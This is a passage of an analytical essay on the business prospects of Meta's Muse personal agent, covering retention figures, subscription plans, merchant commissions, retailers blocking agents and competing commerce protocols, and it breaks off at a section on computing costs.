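The same 25% could come from very different patterns of use. If a quarter of the people used Muse every day and the rest had given up on it, 2.5 million people would use it in a week. If everybody used it on a random one day in four, about 8.7 million would. The Information's figure of just over 4 million is much closer to 2.5 million, so Muse seems to have a core of people who use it regularly and a larger group who tried it and stopped using it.

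If the daily and weekly figures describe the same period, the average weekly user uses Muse about four days a week. But the weekly figures are probably from earlier, when fewer people had set up an agent. If 7 million had set one up, for example, a quarter would be 1.75 million and the average would be about three days a week. Either average would be good for such a new product.

However, about a million of the weekly users gave Muse no prompt. Some of them may only have opened one of the suggestions or reminders that Muse sends without being asked. If Zuckerberg's 25% includes them, fewer than 2.5 million people a day are prompting Muse.

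Growth also seems to have slowed. Muse reached 10 million set-ups in 43 days, an average of roughly 230,000 a day. It then grew from at least 10 million on 21 October to almost 12 million on 9 November, which is at most about 105,000 a day. This assumes that both totals count set-ups and that the later one was current when Ingham published it.

### The comparison with Threads

Retention is the share of people who start using a product and are still using it after a set time, such as 30 days. Zuckerberg said Muse's retention was more than twice that of Threads, Meta's rival to X, at the same early stage. He also said it was better than the early retention of other AI apps. Without the percentages, it is hard to tell whether Muse's retention is high, because twice a low figure can still be low.

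Comparing Muse with Threads also favors Muse. Threads had 100 million users within five days, according to *Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence*, but people could join in a few seconds with their Instagram accounts, and many were only curious. Setting up a personal agent and connecting an email account takes more effort, so people who do so are more likely to have a use for the agent. Muse would therefore probably have better retention than early Threads even if the two products were equally good.

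Threads could also lose a larger share of its early users than Muse and still have more left. If Threads kept 10% of its first 100 million users and Muse keeps 20% of its first 10 million, Threads would have 10 million left and Muse would have 2 million. Threads' later growth is more encouraging for Meta. Zuckerberg says Threads now has more monthly users than X despite its weak start, and Meta can give Muse as much time to grow if it is willing to pay for the computing.

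A bigger problem with the October figures is that nearly all users were new. Hardly anyone outside Meta had used Muse for much longer than six weeks, and many had used it for only a few days. New users are curious, which raises the share who use it on a given day. Suppose that share is 40% for people in their first week and 20% after that. If a quarter of all accounts are less than a week old, the overall share is 25%, the same as Zuckerberg's figure. If growth then slows until only 5% of accounts are that new, the overall share falls to 21%, even though nobody's habits have changed.

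Zuckerberg also told analysts that retention among early users improves the longer they have had Muse. That happens with most products, because the people who don't like them leave first.

He also said Muse Wonder had improved answers and increased activity and retention. But Meta had released Wonder only nine days before the call, and planned to offer it to paying subscribers first. Unless Meta had tested Wonder on users earlier, it had at most nine days of retention data, largely from people who liked Muse enough to pay for it.

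### What people do with Muse

Shopping is the most common use. More than a quarter of users have used Muse for something related to shopping, and the average order is over $200. In the first week, Meta had to get Stripe to raise its credit limits, as Osmonbekov reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (2026). The next most common uses are personal productivity and work with connected services such as email and calendars.

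A quarter of users have shopped with Muse and a quarter use it each day, but these may not be the same people. Someone who asked it about one pair of shoes in September and never came back may count as a shopper. By October, most users had not shopped with it.

Witman reports that Wang uses Muse to search for loose-leaf teas from farms in Taiwan and Japan. This task suits an agent because the search is slow and tedious for a person, and a poor result does little harm. People can also ask Muse to fill in forms, make reservations and pay bills, where mistakes do more harm.

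People outside Meta have had mixed results with Muse. In the keyboard sale, for example, it found a buyer but misjudged what the seller would want. Somebody outside Meta would have to give it a few hundred ordinary tasks to find out how often it completes a whole job correctly, including tasks where it should stop and ask.

### Other agents people could choose

People who want a personal agent but not Meta's can turn to OpenClaw, if they can manage the set-up, or to the start-up Instinct. Apple can also put its new Siri on iPhones without users having to download an app.

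Muse's early retention comes from a period when many users couldn't choose a similar agent from Google or Microsoft, and it could fall once they can. *Meta’s AI agent Muse launches in the UK* (Clifton, 2026) calls Muse the first AI agent product that a Big Tech company has launched in the country. *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Expands to the European Union* (Vegvari, 2026) lists Gmail, Google Calendar and Outlook among the services people can connect to Muse. Google and Microsoft own those services, so either company could offer an agent that already has the user's mail and appointments.

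### New countries

Meta launched Muse in North America first and held back a worldwide launch because Muse needs so much computing power. If a billion people set up Muse and a quarter of them used it each day, Meta would have to run agents for 250 million people daily, 100 times as many as in October.

Meta has expanded Muse's availability quickly since the October call. By 9 November it had released Muse in Mexico, Singapore and Japan, among other places. The United Kingdom followed later that month, and Meta announced the European Union launch on 7 December (*Meet Muse*, 2026). Mexico, Singapore, Japan, the UK and the EU together have roughly 780 million people, about twice as many as the United States and Canada. Muse's next worldwide user total should therefore be much higher, even if Muse has become no more popular in the countries where it first launched.

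Besides computing power, Meta has other reasons to launch Muse country by country. It needs local shops to work with Muse, and before the UK launch it was planning partnerships with several retailers there. It also has to deal with each government. On 30 October, a group of British regulators warned that agents could "amplify and accelerate risks and introduce new ones", Ingham reports. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, is collecting evidence on agents.

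Meta told the European Commission about Muse before launching it. Muse is not currently a "core platform service" under the Digital Markets Act, a law that puts extra duties on the largest technology companies, including limits on how they combine people's data across services. If the Commission later designated Muse as one, it would probably look more closely at the optional link between the agent and Meta's other apps.

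### WhatsApp, glasses and the Muse Charm

WhatsApp could bring Muse more new users than any device, especially in Europe, where many people use WhatsApp every day. But when Muse appeared in European app stores, Meta had not confirmed that the WhatsApp version would work throughout the EU, according to Vegvari.

Meta's hardware is less far along:

| Way to use Muse | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| The app and the web | Available since the US launch |
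| WhatsApp | Available since the US launch, but not confirmed for the whole EU |
| AI glasses | Promised in October for the following month; planned in the EU for the coming months |
| Muse Charm | Scheduled to ship in 2026, with no price announced in September |

On the October call, Zuckerberg said that sales of Meta's glasses were growing fast and that Muse would eventually be the most important part of them. Someone wearing them could ask Muse about a broken tap without photographing and describing it. But people who buy the glasses almost certainly already own a phone that runs Muse, so the glasses are more likely to increase how often people use Muse than how many people have it.

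The same goes for the Muse Charm, a strapless smartwatch whose screen shows the animated agent. Bloomberg, citing people familiar with Meta's plans, reported that it would cost about as much as a smartwatch. Few people will spend that much on a device for an agent they don't already like. Strong sales would be good evidence of attachment to Muse but would add little to the number of users.

### Figures that would show a lasting habit

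The number of people who have ever set up Muse includes those who have stopped using it, so it can't show whether people are leaving. Daily and weekly totals count only people who used Muse in that period, but launches in new countries could keep those totals rising for a year or more while Americans lose interest.

A better measure would follow the same people over time. Meta could report how many of the people who had set up Muse by 21 October 2026 still prompted it at least once a week in late April 2027. Six months is long enough for curiosity to wear off, and counting prompts leaves out people who only open Muse's reminders. Separate figures for each country would show whether the American result held elsewhere.

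The number of people who give Muse the same kind of job again would also be useful, because someone who lets it renegotiate a second bill has judged the first result good enough. Chatting is weaker evidence, since people can do that with any chatbot. The number who keep their email connected after six months would be a useful sign of trust.

If about 3 million of the first 10 million people were still prompting Muse every week in April, Muse would have kept an audience about as large as the one The Information found soon after launch. If only 1 million were, Muse would be a product for enthusiasts, and many of its accounts would be unused.

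## Will users pay? The free tier and the $20 and $100 plans

Even if millions of people keep using Muse, most will probably never pay for it directly, because Meta intends the free version to be enough for them. Since the launch, however, Meta has added reasons to subscribe, including phone calls.

### What each plan includes

Meta measures use of Muse in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A token is about three-quarters of an English word. Free users get up to 100 million tokens a week, according to Sources' *Mark Zuckerberg on Muse, Meta's biggest AI bet yet*, Alex Heath's write-up of his September interview. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* gives the names of the paid plans as Power and Maximum. MBI Deep Dives' *First Impression of Muse*, by an investment writer who tried the agent on its first day, lists the limits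 that Meta offered him:

| | Free | Power | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per month | $0 | $20 | $100 |
| Tokens per week | Up to 100 million | 500 million | 3 billion |
| Phone calls to US businesses (since November) | No | Yes | Yes |

Two months later, Free Press Journal's *Meta Muse India Pricing Tipped* (2026) gave the same limits for the paid plans, but the newspaper could not confirm them.

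A hundred million tokens is about 75 million words, far more than anyone could read in a week. An agent uses them quickly because it rereads the conversation and the current web page each time it chooses an action. If each action took 50,000 tokens, the free allowance would cover 2,000 actions, or 50 jobs of 40 actions each. That should be plenty for someone who wants help with a bill and a few bookings.

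The investment writer used 81% of his free weekly allowance in about a day. He had Muse search his email, look for a holiday house, shop for a jacket and try to order dinner. At that rate he would need about 567 million tokens a week, more than the Power plan provides. Few people will use Muse as heavily as a reviewer on his first day, but a keen user can clearly reach the free limit. The technology site tbreak reports that an in-app meter warns people before they have to pay.

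Subscribers also get better models, and Meta planned to give them Muse Wonder first. Speed is a weaker reason to pay, since the investment writer already found the free version fast.

The biggest change since launch is that Muse can now phone restaurants, insurers and cable companies. Meta began testing the calls in September and opened them to all US subscribers in November (Keverenge, 2026, *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month*). They would help the customer with the broadband bill if the provider discussed prices only by phone.

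However, that customer might need only one month of the Power plan. If a call saved them $15 a month for a year, they would gain $180 for a $20 subscription and could then cancel, leaving Meta with only $20. To keep people subscribed, Muse needs to do work that recurs every week, such as sorting email. Keverenge notes that Google also offers calls on eligible Pixel phones, and that the start-up Instinct has a similar service.

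### Why Meta charges for an agent

Facebook can be free because another hour of scrolling costs Meta little and shows the user more advertisements. Another hour of work by Muse costs Meta more and doesn't show the user more advertisements. If Meta set no limit, a few people could run their agents day and night and take up capacity that others need. A price makes heavy users decide whether the extra work is worth it, so it would be useful to Meta even if it raised little money.

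Meta's prices for developers give a rough idea of what the allowances are worth. EconoTimes' *Meta Prices Muse Ember at $0.10 Per Million Input Tokens* (2026) reports that Ember, the company's cheap model for agents, costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Input that the model has recently processed and can reuse costs $0.004 per million tokens. These rates apply to requests of up to 200,000 tokens.

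Suppose that 95% of an agent's tokens are reused input, 4% are new input and 1% are output. A million tokens would then cost a developer about 1.3 cents. At that rate, a full month's allowance would be worth about $5.50 on the free plan, $28 on the $20 Power plan and $166 on the $100 Maximum plan, so subscribers who used all of it would get more computing than their money would buy at developers' prices. Most people won't use their full allowance, the mix of tokens is a guess, and developers' prices are not Meta's costs. But a more expensive model such as Wonder would make the gap between the allowance's value and the subscription price much wider, so Meta needs limits on the paid plans as well.

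The free plan is also meant to help Meta compete. Heath argues that it makes Muse very hard to beat on price, especially for start-ups such as Instinct that have no advertising profits to pay for their users. The investment writer doubts that even OpenAI would give away so much, because it can sell the same computing profitably through Codex, its coding product. But the more Meta gives away, the fewer users will need to subscribe.

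### The $200 plan and rivals' prices

Three months before the launch, The Information's *Meta’s $200 AI Agent ‘Hatch’, Sam Altman-back Helion Valuation Hits $15.5B* (4 June 2026) described internal plans to charge up to $200 a month for the agent, which Meta then called Hatch. The most expensive Muse plan launched at $100 a month.

Rivals' prices may help to explain the change. In *Meta's Premium Branding Mess*, Siegler notes that Google introduced a $100 plan in May and confusingly gave it the same name as its more expensive top plan, Google AI Ultra. Anthropic charges $100 a month for Claude Max and has an Ultra plan above it. OpenAI charges $20, according to Neely's *Meta free-agent economics* (2026). Meta chose two prices that customers already knew. It had no record in this market and would have had trouble justifying twice as much for a new agent.

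Meta's and Anthropic's plans differ more than their prices do. Anthropic sells Max largely to people who use Claude for work. Max includes Claude Code, a programming tool, and lets Claude produce reports and spreadsheets in the background. It also covers Anthropic's Fable models, which subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan pay for by use, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*. If Meta gives Wonder to everyone on the $20 plan, it will be more generous with its best model than Anthropic is.

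A freelance programmer who earns $50 an hour recovers the price of Max by saving two hours a month. Muse mostly helps people with shopping and personal organisation, and saving two hours on those doesn't usually earn them $100. Some people will pay for the free time anyway, as they pay for cleaners, but Anthropic's and Google's sales of $100 plans are weak evidence that Meta can sell one for household jobs.

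### Meta's other AI subscriptions

Muse is one of several products Meta now sells by subscription. Hutchinson (*Meta adds new AI subscription packages*, 2026) linked new plans in August to Meta's wish to earn money from its AI investments. Plans in the main family, Meta One, cost between $2.99 and $499 a month (Bell, *Meta adds new subscription tiers for businesses, creators and 'AI power users'*, 2026).

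Some Meta One plans, including Plus and Premium, are for ordinary users of the Meta AI chatbot. Android Authority put the US prices of these two at about $8 and $20, and reported that Meta would test them first in Singapore, Guatemala and Bolivia. Subscribers can generate more images and videos and make more use of Thinking mode, which is for harder questions. Plans for businesses and creators include Essential, which comes with Meta's verified badge and monitoring for accounts that impersonate the subscriber. Meta also sells monthly plans for Muse Code. Newsquawk's *Meta (META) launches monthly paid subscription plans for Muse code* describes their importance as "strategic rather than financial", because Meta usually announces new ways of earning money long before they bring in much.

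Muse also has a weekly allowance, whereas Meta says a Meta One subscriber who reaches the limit has to wait for the next billing cycle. The shorter wait suits an agent with regular duties, because people would soon stop relying on an assistant that left their email unsorted for three weeks.

### What subscriptions could bring in

At its third-quarter 2026 pace, Meta's revenue is about $258 billion a year. The table compares that with four possible outcomes for Muse. The subscriber numbers are assumptions, and the Muse revenue is before app-store fees and computing costs.

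| Assumption | Subscribers | Revenue per year | Compared with Meta's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of 10 million users pay $20 a month | 500,000 | $120 million | 0.05% |
| One million people pay $100 a month | 1 million | $1.2 billion | 0.5% |
| Enough people pay $20 to reach $10 billion | About 42 million | $10 billion | 3.9% |
| Enough people pay $100 to reach $10 billion | About 8.3 million | $10 billion | 3.9% |

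Meta takes in $120 million about every four hours. To make $10 billion a year from the Power plan alone, it would need as many subscribers as one-ninth of the population of the United States and Canada. From Maximum alone, it would need more than eight in ten of the first 10 million people who set up Muse to subscribe. The equipment Meta is buying in 2026 could add $25 billion a year to its depreciation, and $10 billion would cover less than half of that.

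Many people therefore expect subscriptions to remain a supplement. Neely, an Australian business adviser, wrote in late September that he did not expect Meta to charge for Muse at all, and that the money would come from commissions and paid recommendations. Meta was already charging when he wrote this, but he may still be right about where most of the money will come from.

The more optimistic view is that the first 10 million users are a poor guide to a service meant for billions. Suppose Muse reaches a billion users and 5% of them pay, with four subscribers on Power for every one on Maximum. The average subscription would be $36 a month:

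1 billion × 5% × $36 × 12 months = $21.6 billion a year

That is about 8% of Meta's current revenue, and would be by far the largest business it has ever had outside advertising. But this calculation assumes that people in poor countries are as likely to subscribe as Americans and pay the same prices. Meta may not lower its prices much for them. Free Press Journal cites a report, which Meta has not confirmed, that Power will cost 1,799 rupees in India and Maximum 8,999, about 5% less than the US prices. If 5% of 300 million users in rich countries subscribed, but only 1% of 700 million elsewhere, the revenue estimate would fall to about $9.5 billion.

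Meta's glasses could raise the share of Muse users who pay. On the October call, Zuckerberg said Meta does not price its hardware to make large profits and expects Muse to bring in many more subscriptions as sales of glasses grow, according to Eastmoney. People who have bought glasses have already shown they will spend money on Meta's technology. An agent that processes camera video for much of the day would also use far more computing than one that answers messages, so its owner would reach the free limit sooner. But the extra computing would also cost Meta more, which would use up some of the added revenue.

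Better models could also persuade more people to pay, because Muse's mistakes currently give them good reasons not to. When the investment writer tried to order dinner through DoorDash, Muse got stuck logging in and he gave up after three attempts. It also chose a deodorant on Amazon with slow delivery, although he found faster options in the Amazon app. After a day with Muse, he did not expect to use it for hotels, deliveries or shopping. He also thought that people who had connected all their accounts to one agent would be reluctant to repeat the work with another, which would help Meta keep its subscribers.

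But improvements in AI also make it harder to charge. As models become cheaper to run, Meta and its rivals can give away abilities that people used to pay for. An agent that makes phone calls is worth $20 a month to some people today, but it may not be if every new phone comes with one. To hold on to its subscribers, Meta has to keep finding things that free agents can't do.

The pessimistic view is more likely to be right for the next year or two. Muse would need hundreds of millions of users, or much more than 5% of its users paying, before subscriptions made a noticeable difference to a company of Meta's size.

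### The number Meta has not given

Meta has not disclosed how many people subscribe to Muse, though Zuckerberg gave figures for accounts, daily use and the average order in October. Companies rarely hold back a number that would impress investors, so the omission may mean that there are few subscribers, but the plans were only six weeks old at the time.

Investors can't work out how many users pay from Meta's accounts either. Muse subscriptions would probably be counted in the apps' other revenue, which was $1.1 billion in the third quarter. Half a million Power subscribers would add $30 million a quarter, less than 3% of that total. Other revenue grew by 59% in a year with hardly any of the growth coming from Muse, so nobody could pick out a change that small.

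The most useful figure would be the share of people who have had Muse for at least six months and are still paying, given separately for Power and Maximum. It would leave out free trials and people who subscribe for one phone call. With the same mix of plans as before, a 5% share would bring in about $22 a year per Muse user from subscriptions. A 20% share would bring in about $86 per user, or $8.6 billion a year from 100 million users.

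Neither figure comes close to Zuckerberg's forecast. He expects Muse to eventually earn more per user than Meta's apps earn from each American, which is several hundred dollars a year. Even if every user bought the Power plan, Meta would get only $240 a year from each. His forecast therefore depends mainly on what merchants will pay.

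## Will merchants pay? Commissions on what Muse buys

Merchants do not yet appear to pay Meta anything when Muse buys from them. On the October call, Zuckerberg described commissions as a plan and gave neither a rate nor a starting date. Meta normally builds a large audience for a product before trying to earn money from it. Mark Mahaney, an analyst at Evercore ISI, asked whether Meta could do the same with something as expensive to run as an agent. Sunny K S, in *Meta's Muse AI*, quotes Zuckerberg as replying that Meta would work on earning money "somewhat sooner on this than our normal playbook".

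### How Muse buys something

Suppose a customer asks Muse for a coffee machine for $200 or less. Muse opens shops' websites in its browser, compares machines, puts one in the basket and goes to the checkout. It then shows the customer the total and waits for approval, as Sataua (2026) explains in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out*.

If the customer agrees, Muse pays through Stripe's Link. More than a million businesses can take payment from Link directly, and at other shops Muse enters a single-use card from Link in the ordinary payment form, according to FinWave Japan's *Stripeのデジタルウォレット「Link」、MetaのAI「Muse」の代理決済に対応* (2026). The shop gets its money as it would from any card customer and sends out the machine.

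At a hypothetical commission of 5%, the shop would then owe Meta $10. But an ordinary card payment doesn't set aside part of the price for whoever sent the customer, so Meta would need an agreement with the shop or with a company that handles the shop's sales. This makes Shopify, which supplies the software behind many online shops, a valuable partner. On 22 September, Albu (2026) reported in *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI* that Muse would be able to pay through Shopify's checkout, Shop Pay. On 1 October, Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta’s Muse will soon be able to complete purchases for users* that this was still coming "soon".

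| Part of a purchase | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Finding a product and filling the basket | Available since launch, except where a shop blocks Muse |
| Approval by the customer | Available since launch |
| Payment through Link | Available since launch |
| Payment through Shop Pay | Announced in September, not yet available on 1 October |
| Commission to Meta | Planned, with no public rate or date |

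### What people have bought so far

Over a quarter of Muse's users have used it for something related to shopping, with an average order of over $200. That average includes travel, according to Eastmoney's summary of the October call, so a few expensive trips could raise it well above the price of a typical order. If nine orders in ten were worth $100 and the tenth was a $1,200 trip, the average would be $210. Meta has not said how many orders people have placed, so nobody outside the company can work out their total value.

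A rough example shows the scale. About 2.5 million people were using Muse on any given day in October. Assume that this many people each place one $200 order a month, and that every shop pays 5%:

2.5 million × $200 × 12 months = $6 billion of purchases a year

$6 billion × 5% = $300 million a year for Meta

That is about 0.1% of Meta's current revenue. Both the monthly order and the 5% are guesses. If people ordered once every three months, Meta would earn only $100 million.

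If Muse reached the billion users Zuckerberg wants and a quarter of them bought as in the example, the commissions would come to $30 billion a year, more than the roughly $25 billion of annual depreciation that Meta's 2026 spending could produce. But those 250 million people would each have to spend $2,400 a year through Muse, and most of the billion users would live in countries where people have far less to spend than Americans do.

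There are some signs of demand. *Muse Powers 70% Of Agentic Cyber Week Traffic* (Prior, 2026), published on 28 November, reported that Muse accounted for about 70% of AI agents' activity on retail sites at the peak of Cyber Week, the sales around Thanksgiving, according to HUMAN Security, a company that detects automated traffic. The figure measures activity, not sales, so an agent that opens 50 pages and buys nothing counts for more than one that buys from the first page. Agents may also account for only a small part of all online shopping. Still, the figure suggests that Muse is well ahead of other agents, which should help Meta when it asks merchants to pay.

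A Vogue Business survey cited by Sataua is less encouraging. Only 31% of respondents said they would hand their shopping to an AI agent, even one that understood their taste and knew what they had bought before. Some worried about losing control of their spending, and 72% would not share their card details, a concern that Link's single-use cards partly address. The survey asked about clothes and cosmetics, which many people enjoy shopping for, and they may be more willing to let an agent buy routine items such as printer ink.

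### Could Muse earn more per user than Meta's apps?

Zuckerberg expects Muse to earn more per user than the several hundred dollars a year that Meta's apps earn from each American. He bases this on "the amount of commerce that we already see taking place" (quoted in Osmonbekov).

It isn't entirely clear what he was comparing. In Eastmoney's Chinese translation, he adds that the figure refers to the revenue that Muse users generate across Meta's apps. He probably meant only that he was using that revenue as a benchmark. If he was counting revenue from the advertisements Muse users see on Instagram towards Muse's total, the forecast would be almost true already, because any commission would raise the total above its present level. The English quotation ties the forecast to commerce, so it makes more sense to test it as a claim about new revenue.

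Several hundred dollars could be $300 or $500. The table shows how much the average user would have to buy through Muse each year for commissions alone to reach those amounts:

| Commission rate | Purchases needed for $300 | As $200 orders | Purchases needed for $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $15,000 | 75 | $25,000 |
| 5% | $6,000 | 30 | $10,000 |
| 10% | $3,000 | 15 | $5,000 |

At a 5% commission, even the lower target requires the average user to spend $500 a month through Muse. Americans spent a record $257.8 billion online during the 2025 holiday season (November and December), Sataua reports. That is about $475 a month for each of the country's roughly 270 million adults. The average Muse user would therefore have to spend slightly more through Muse every month than the average American adult spends online in a month during the holidays.

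The averages in the table include people who never shop with Muse. If only a quarter of users did, each shopper would have to spend $24,000 a year through Muse for Meta to earn an average of $300 per user.

Zuckerberg's forecast is more plausible if Muse sells services as well as goods. A broadband provider might pay far more than 5% of a month's bill for a customer who will stay for years. If a broadband provider, an insurer and a phone company each paid $100 for a new customer, Meta would earn $300 from someone who switched all three in a year. But few people switch all three every year, and many would want Muse to get their present provider to lower the price instead. Meta would earn no commission on that unless the provider agreed to pay for keeping them.

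Subscriptions would add only about $22 a year per user if 5% of users paid. Based on what Meta has disclosed so far, the forecast would hold only if Meta charged a commission much higher than 5% or a large share of people's spending passed through Muse, and neither is close to happening.

### What a merchant would get for the money

A shop has a good reason to pay if Muse brings it customers it would not otherwise have had. Suppose the shop makes $20 of profit on a $200 coffee machine before commission. After paying Meta $10, it still makes $10 on a new customer. But if the customer would have bought from that shop anyway, the commission takes half of the shop's profit.

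The shop gains only if more than half of Muse's orders are additional. At a commission of 2%, or $4, one additional order in five would be enough. At 10%, the commission would take all of the profit, so the shop would gain nothing even if every order were additional. A shop with higher profit margins could pay more. Sunny K S also notes that merchants might pay if Muse made selling easier, for example by answering customers' questions before they reached the shop.

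Additional orders are hard to count. Someone who asks Muse for a particular brand of coffee machine has probably already chosen it, perhaps after seeing an advertisement, but someone who asks for "a good coffee machine" is more likely to be a new customer for whichever shop Muse picks. Meta could charge less for the first kind of order, but merchants would then have to trust Meta's account of what the customer asked for.

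### Do commissions replace advertising revenue?

A commission is worth less to Meta if the merchant pays it out of its budget for Instagram ads. Suppose the shop now spends $12 on Instagram ads for every machine it sells. If Muse finds the buyers instead, and the shop drops those ads and pays Meta a $10 commission on each machine, Meta loses $2 per sale. If the shop had been spending the $12 on Google ads, Meta would gain the full $10.

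The second case may be common. People often go to Google or Amazon when they already know what they want, and Muse would take over that kind of search. Many Instagram advertisements reach people who weren't looking for anything. Muse does not make those advertisements useless and might make them more valuable, because somebody who sees a jacket on Instagram could ask Muse to buy it in their size before they forget.

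That sale would let Meta charge the merchant twice, for the advertisement and for the purchase. Many merchants would demand a discount on one of the two charges. But even a discounted commission would add to Meta's revenue if the sale would not have happened without Muse.

Meta stands to lose most if people stop browsing its apps because an agent does their shopping. There is no sign of this yet. Eastmoney reports that time spent on Instagram reached a record in the third quarter, but Muse had been out for only three weeks of that quarter and has a tiny fraction of Instagram's users. Advertising brings in about $252 billion a year, so a 0.12% fall in that revenue would offset the $300 million of commissions in the example.

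### Shops that keep agents out

Meta can earn a commission only where Muse can shop. Amazon blocked Muse on 20 September, less than two weeks after its launch. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency concerns, and had first asked Meta to remove Amazon's site from the assistant. *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta refused. People who send Muse to Amazon now get an automatic message about unauthorised access.

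Amazon's concerns may be sincere, but it also has commercial reasons to keep agents out. It has its own shopping assistant, and it sells advertisements on its pages, which are worth less if software browses them instead of people. According to the headline of TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent*, Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too, so its objection is not only to Meta.

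The block hurts Muse's customers as well as Meta. Muse can't be relied on to find the best price if it can't check Amazon, the largest online shop in the United States, and customers who have to look there themselves may as well buy there.

Other retailers allow agents but try to keep control of the sale, and Walmart's work with OpenAI is the best example. In 2025, OpenAI and Stripe introduced a standard that lets an agent complete a purchase inside a ChatGPT conversation while the shop remains the seller, according to *How does agentic commerce work* from AAIF, an industry foundation for AI agents. RetailWire reports that Walmart went beyond listing its products and built its own app inside ChatGPT, with its own customer accounts, loyalty scheme and payments.

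Walmart wanted the customers ChatGPT could bring, but didn't want to become an anonymous supplier behind it. A shop that knows its customers can offer them other products, reward them for coming back and sort out problems directly. Scott Benedict, a retail consultant, told RetailWire he expects many retailers to let agents help people discover products but to insist on "directing the transaction back into their own environments".

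If he is right, Meta will find commissions harder to collect. Meta's partners can record a sale and take a share when Muse pays through a checkout they run, but when Muse only sends the customer to Walmart's checkout, Meta depends on Walmart to report what the customer bought. Advertisers and websites have managed such arrangements for years, but a retailer as large as Walmart can bargain the commission down or refuse to pay one, while a small shop that depends on Muse for its orders can't.

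Rijo (2026), in *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp, US only*, points out that merchants who block automated visitors cannot easily tell a malicious program from an agent buying for a customer. A small shop that blocks both keeps out malicious programs but also turns away buyers.

### Returns, mistakes and fraud

Returns could reduce Meta's commissions. If customers returned a fifth of the purchases by value and Meta refunded the commissions on them, the $300 million in the example would fall to $240 million. An agent could increase returns by misunderstanding what its user wanted, or reduce them by checking sizes and measurements that people overlook.

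Meta has tried to make customers less afraid of mistakes. Muse is the first AI agent covered by Link's purchase protections, which pay for lost or damaged items, some price drops and some return costs. Rijo found that Link's help page gives the limits in pounds, although Muse had launched only in the United States. The limits were £500 for damage, loss or theft, £500 for price drops, £250 for returns and £1,000 for refunds that a shop fails to provide. The insurer Cover Genius decides whether a claim qualifies. These limits would cover an average Muse order, but not every expensive trip.

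Muse's mistakes still cost the shop money when the customer is insured. If Muse orders the wrong machine, the shop has to pay staff to handle the return and may have to sell the machine as used. If the customer tells the card company that they never agreed to the purchase, the shop may lose both the money and the machine. Muse's approval step creates a record that could settle such a dispute, but only if the shop or its payment company can access it.

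The one-time card limits what a thief can do with a stolen number, but it gives less protection against someone who takes over the agent and can approve purchases in the customer's name. Shops will be slow to pay a commission on Muse's orders if those orders lead to more disputes than ordinary ones.

### The protocol Meta backs

Meta's answer to much of the resistance is the Personal Agent Protocol, an open protocol it is helping to develop. According to Osmonbekov, its partners include Shopify and Walmart. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta discusses protocols for agentic commerce* that Sierra, which builds customer-service agents, is helping to design the protocol.

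Hutchinson explains that shops fear thousands of agents could crash a site by each refreshing a page 500 times a minute to be first in line for a new product, which no person could do. Agents might also look for security flaws or find ways around limits on how many items each customer can buy. The protocol is meant to let a business check whom an agent is acting for and see what the agent does on its website or with its own agent. A shop could then let in a customer's agent and limit how fast it works, instead of having to block or admit every agent.

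Shared rules also save work. Handa (2026), in a presentation on the website of the web-standards body W3C, argues that custom connections between agents and shops don't scale. If five companies' agents each needed a separate connection to each of 1,000 shops, that would take 5,000 connections. A common standard would need only 1,005 implementations, one for each company and shop.

The difficulty is that Meta's protocol isn't the first. Google launched its Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) in January 2026 with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart, according to PPC Land's *Google launches protocol for AI agents to shop across platforms*. UCP lets an agent look up a shop's current products and use the customer's loyalty benefits. Muse seems to use it too. Rijo describes an inspection of Muse's code that found three checkout methods, one of which sends Shopify orders through UCP.

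| Standard | Main backers | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (2025) | OpenAI and Stripe | Completing a purchase inside ChatGPT |
| Universal Commerce Protocol (January 2026) | Google, Shopify and several large retailers | Finding products, ordering and using loyalty benefits |
| Personal Agent Protocol (in development) | Meta, Sierra, Shopify and Walmart | Identifying people's agents and showing businesses what they do |

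The three standards overlap, but a shop could use more than one. For example, it could use Meta's rules to identify an agent and Google's to take its order. Shopify and Walmart are backing both Google's protocol and Meta's, which suggests that they want to be open to any agent that brings customers without depending on one company.

An open protocol would give Muse more shops to buy from, but it would not make those shops pay Meta. If Google or OpenAI adopted the same protocol and charged no commission because it earned money from subscriptions or advertisements, shops would have a strong argument for paying Meta less. Meta could not easily retaliate by sending customers elsewhere, since favouring shops that pay would undermine people's trust in Muse.

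Osmonbekov reports that Susan Li told analysts adoption "will likely be uneven" because some businesses don't want to give up their relationships with customers. She expects more to join once agents have shown they can operate safely. That is reasonable, but safety was only one of the reasons for staying out, and Amazon could be satisfied that Muse was safe and still prefer its customers to visit Amazon.

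### What would settle the question

Meta could answer much of the question by publishing three numbers for 2027: the total value of purchases through Muse after returns, the commission it collected on them, and the number of people who bought something through Muse in at least six different months. The first two would give the average commission rate across all shops, including those that pay nothing. The third would show how many people regularly shop through Muse, rather than using it for a single purchase such as a holiday.

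Merchants need a different test, because even if sales through Muse were high, they would not know how many of those sales they would have made anyway. A retail chain could connect to Muse in a randomly chosen half of US states and compare total sales between the two halves, including sales on its own website and in its stores. If connecting to Muse raised total sales by much less than the value of the orders placed through it, the chain would know that it was mostly paying commissions on purchases by customers it already had.

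Meta could test whether commissions replace advertising revenue by offering Muse to a random group of Instagram users in a new country a few months before everyone else there. It could then compare the combined revenue from advertisements and commissions in the two groups. This would miss merchants who cut their advertising budgets for the whole country, so Meta would also have to watch whether the merchants that pay the most commission start to spend less on advertisements.

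## What Muse costs to run and what else the computing capacity can earn

Meta makes a profit on Muse only if merchants and subscribers pay more than the cost of Muse's computing, which Meta has not published. On the October call, Zuckerberg said that Muse used a great deal of computing power but that this was about to change.

### Why an agent costs more than a chatbot

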